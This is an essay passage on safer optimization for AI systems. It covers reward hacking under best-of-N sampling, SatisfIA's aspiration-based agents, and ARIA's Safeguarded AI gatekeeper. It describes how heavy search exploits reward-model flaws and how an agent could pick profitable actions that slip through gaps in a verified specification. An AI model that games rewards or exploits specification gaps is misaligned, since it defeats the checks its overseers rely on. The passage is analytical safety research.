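On the reasoning test, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was almost always wrong. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best there, which suggests the reward model was nearly useless for those questions. These results come from one small model and a few reward models, so they don't show how large the effect would be in the strongest current systems.

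Theory also gives a reason to expect the decline. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in unfavourable cases the loss from best-of-*N* is at least about 0.17 · *ε* · √*N*, where *ε* measures the reward model's error. Going from 8 answers to 512 multiplies this minimum loss by eight. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies Soft Best-of-*n*, which lets the designer choose a point between sampling from the base model and always taking the highest-scoring answer.

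This evidence supports searching less, but it doesn't show that accepting the first answer is always safer than keeping the best. Best-of-*N* can't select an answer it never drew, so it makes any given answer at most *N* times as likely as a single draw would. Keeping the best of 100 answers can therefore make a harmful answer at most 100 times as likely, and the same limit applies to accepting the first answer that passes a test that 1% pass. If that test is a score cutoff on the same reward model, both methods can select answers that score well because of the model's flaws. The first-feasible rule is milder only if the test is easier to pass or checks something more reliable.

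Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to summarize how far a method moves from its base distribution. For repeated draws, it equals ln(1/*f*), or 4.6 when 1% of draws pass. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it to compare different methods, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. The ratio *t* is more informative about rare disasters because it measures the largest increase in any plan's probability instead of an average.

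### Aspiration-based agents

Another way to avoid maximizing is to give an agent a target that it should hit instead of exceed. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, calls such a target an aspiration. An agent whose aspiration is ten apples on average can't buy as many as possible, whereas a satisficer that needs at least ten still can.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. An aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent first calculates which average totals it can reach from each situation. At each step, it picks a few candidate actions, gives each its own target, and chooses among them with probabilities that keep the overall average within the aspiration.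 After seeing what happens, it updates the target for the next step. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is achievable, the average result is guaranteed to meet it.

An agent can meet a target on average and still cause extreme outcomes, though. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this target in expectation by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming.

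An example adapted from the project's own shows how much plans that meet the same target can differ. An agent wants four apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three. If it walks, it always arrives, and it can buy one pack two-thirds of the time and two packs otherwise. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time only two-thirds of the time, and it can buy two packs whenever it does. Both plans average four apples, but walking always yields at least three, while taking the bus yields none a third of the time.

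SatisfIA treats this freedom as an advantage. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a given function, but many can meet an aspiration, so a designer can choose among those for safety. The project suggests criteria such as how much disorder the agent could cause and how changed it leaves the world.

Simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions can end up causing them. In one example, an agent must collect 14 apples in a week and can harvest at most six a day. The researchers tried two similar criteria. Under one, the agent harvested the maximum on the first two days. Under the other, it did nothing for four days and had to harvest the maximum on the last two. They conclude that an agent shouldn't strictly minimize any such criterion, and that even a combination of many criteria might omit something important. They prefer to make safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness.

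This is a more deliberate way to choose among acceptable outcomes than taking whichever one a solver finds first. But the guarantee covers only the quantities in the aspiration, so unlike a trusted base distribution, it doesn't limit harm that the designer forgot to measure. The project also leaves aside the problem of an agent that gets others to maximize on its behalf.

### Formally specified safety constraints

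Some proposals would let powerful AI systems act only within limits that a computer can check mathematically. The best-known is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme would develop formal models of the world, formal specifications, and proof certificates that software can check. ARIA has since shifted the programme's focus towards mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity.

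The actions a guardrail permits form a feasible set. An agent needs another rule to choose among them, such as its own objective or a random draw. Dima and colleagues, who compare their aspirations to a safety specification, make that choice part of the design. ARIA funds six teams to study how specifications and verification can reflect societal values, and the choice among permitted actions would fit within that work.

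The choice between feasible solutions matters even if the specification covers every serious danger. Two electricity schedules can both have proof certificates even though a plant's owner makes far more money under one than the other, so someone still has to decide which is fairer.

If the specification has a gap, the choice also affects safety. Suppose it overlooks a kind of failure that occurs in one of every million schedules from a trusted source, and that the gatekeeper accepts one schedule in 20. Using the first accepted schedule from that source causes the failure at most once in 50,000 decisions. If the failure raises profits, an agent that searches the permitted schedules for the most profitable one could cause it every day, and every schedule would come with a valid proof.
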